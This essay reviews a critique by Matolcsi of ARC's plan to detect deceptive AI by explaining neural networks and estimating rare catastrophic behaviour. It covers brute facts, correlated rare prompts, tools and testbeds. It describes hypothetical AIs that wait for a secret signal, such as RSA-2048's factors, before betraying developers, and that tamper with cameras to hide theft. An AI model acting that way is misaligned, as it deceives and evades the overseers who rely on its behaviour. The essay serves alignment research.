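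An algorithm that looks for the best explanation of a model can also explain too much. Suppose the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. The algorithm might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never get to the part of the model that matters for deception.

ARC's answer has changed since Matolcsi wrote. In 2025 it would have treated some facts about computation as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. An ARC researcher writes in a 2026 reply to Matolcsi that ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than one could by playing a number of games. ARC would accept brute facts only about data from outside the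 system, and would prefer simple ones. It takes very few parameters to describe the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas the fact that a model always behaves nicely is, according to the reply, about as complicated as the model itself.

This is an improvement, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling the result an empirical regularity. Simplicity also seems a reasonable way to tell harmless brute facts from dangerous ones. But ARC has not yet tried it on a model trained on real data, which, according to the reply, is not its main focus at the moment.

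The consequences for rare events can be enormous. In his post on low-probability estimation, Matolcsi imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together with probability

$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3=8\times10^{-12}.$$

But people who write untrue prompts may also tend to write unkind ones. If one in a hundred untrue prompts also has the other two properties, the probability is $2\times10^{-6}$, or 250,000 times higher. The 10,000 samples would probably include no such prompt, and no amount of analyzing the network's weights would correct the estimate unless the model had learned the correlation.

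ARC replies that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's knowledge. A model that is waiting for a signal to betray its developers must have some idea of how likely that signal is. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for deception. But this standard would make the estimates much less useful for ordinary failures, because a model probably doesn't know how often odd prompts will make it misbehave. He also never worked out what it means for a model to "know" a probability. If the model explicitly thinks about the probability while it plans, extracting that number is the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge.

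One way around this is to define the inputs mathematically. Neyman suggests using a generative model that turns random noise into realistic inputs, and treating it and the model under study as one large network. The combined network's inputs are random noise, which ARC's methods can handle. But developers have to train the generative model on real data, so the estimator needs an explanation of that model too. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, a participant familiar with ARC's thinking said that this only moves the problem to the generative model. An ARC researcher in the same discussion had first hoped to postpone the issue, but came to agree that no realistic application to alignment can avoid it.

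None of ARC's testbeds addresses this obstacle. Wu and Hilton's inputs were independent tokens, and the inputs for the random networks and AlgZoo were drawn from normal distributions. Matolcsi supports starting with tasks like these but fears that they avoid the questions that worry him most. ARC says it could quickly test its ideas about real data once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

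### Tools, training stages and secret signals

Matolcsi raises several other problems that none of the testbeds addresses:

| Obstacle | ARC's response |
|---|---|
| The AI relies on outside tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine | Learn facts about the tools from data, then explain the AI's behavior given those facts |
| The AI hires people or builds another AI, and the explanation just assumes that they pursue their goals honestly | An aligned AI may fail to align the systems it builds, so offer it the same help as human researchers |
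| The explanation has to begin while the model is learning to predict text, before anyone has chosen a behavior to explain | Explain why the model predicts text well, then adapt this explanation during later training |
| The AI waits for a signal that nobody can yet produce | Develop more sophisticated forms of estimation, or rely on anomaly detection |

It is hard to avoid assuming that agents pursue their goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves. But the same reasoning would explain why cameras show a safe diamond by saying that a competent AI wants them to show one. That explanation holds whether the AI protects the diamond or steals it and tampers with the cameras.

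The need to begin early could also be a practical problem. If a company only keeps training a model it built years ago, ARC will have missed the stage in which most of the structure appeared. Matolcsi believes ARC accepts that this could be fatal to its plans, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

Training an AI to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe could fail even if every estimate were accurate, because the AI could wait for a secret signal before causing one. In Christiano's old example, the signal is the prime factors of RSA-2048, which the AI can easily check once somebody has found them. Until then, a random guess at one factor would succeed about once in $10^{308}$ tries, so the estimated probability of a catastrophe would be about as small, which is far too small to influence training. ARC acknowledges the problem, but Matolcsi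 knows of no proposed solution that uses estimation alone.

### Why passing an easy test proves little

ARC's best defense of its testbeds is that a method meant for every network must also work on the easy ones. Researchers can therefore show that a method doesn't work on every network by testing it on a random four-layer network, without building an advanced AI. A method that passes this test may still fail on all harder networks.

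Suppose that somebody gives a method a probability $p$ of working on every network, and that a method which does not work on every network has a probability $q$ of passing the testbed anyway. A method that works on every network always passes. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{works}\mid\text{passes})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q},\qquad \Pr(\text{works}\mid\text{fails})=0.$$

According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he gives them about zero. Suppose the chance is 10%. If 80% of flawed methods would pass the testbed, a pass raises the chance only to 12%, while a failure lowers it to zero. If only 10% of flawed methods would pass, a pass raises it to 53%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence on a testbed that flawed methods rarely pass. Wide, shallow random networks are a poor choice by this measure, because many methods that would be useless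 on a trained network could do well on them.

The argument assumes that the testbed is easier in every way that matters. That is true by definition for a method that should work on all networks, but it may not be true for a tool with a narrower purpose. The steering vector that helped with Sonnet 4.5 would be meaningless in a random network, which doesn't represent the concept of a test. Sampling is also harder to beat on a small network. A method's failure on a small network can therefore refute a claim about all networks without showing that the method would be useless on a large trained one.

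It also matters whether a method failed or researchers failed to find one. ARC was still looking for a method for the 432-parameter network, so no method failed in the sense of the formula. Suppose its researchers had a 30% chance of finding a complete explanation if ARC's theory is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. If the theory started with a 10% probability of being right, their failure lowers that only to about 8%, while success would have raised it to 40%. A success on a hard testbed can therefore be more informative about the theory as a whole than a failure. But if the search had been thorough enough to succeed 90% of the time under a correct theory, failure would lower the probability to about 1%.

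In its 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC predicts that if the plan fails, it will probably fail even in a well-defined setting such as a Python interpreter, so ARC loses little by leaving real data until later. This prediction is a judgment about where most of the difficulty lies, and it does not follow from the fact that a universal method has to work on easy cases. Matolcsi thinks most of the difficulty lies in what the easy cases leave out.

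Partial success could still be useful. One ARC researcher thinks the best case for the agenda is a formal way of explaining networks that people can apply convincingly, even if they use it for something other than ARC's current plans. Matolcsi also thinks a useful technique may come out of ARC's work by accident, as sparse autoencoders came out of interpretability research. That comparison is less favorable to ARC now that the DeepMind team has concluded that sparse autoencoders did not justify the effort the field put into them.

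Matolcsi has said he would be impressed if ARC explained only networks that find the second-largest number, but he would want to study the details before expecting the method to work elsewhere. He would be extremely surprised if a single method explained several networks that perform different tasks, and would begin to hope that it could also work on real data. ARC could run this test without building new networks, because AlgZoo already contains networks for four different tasks.
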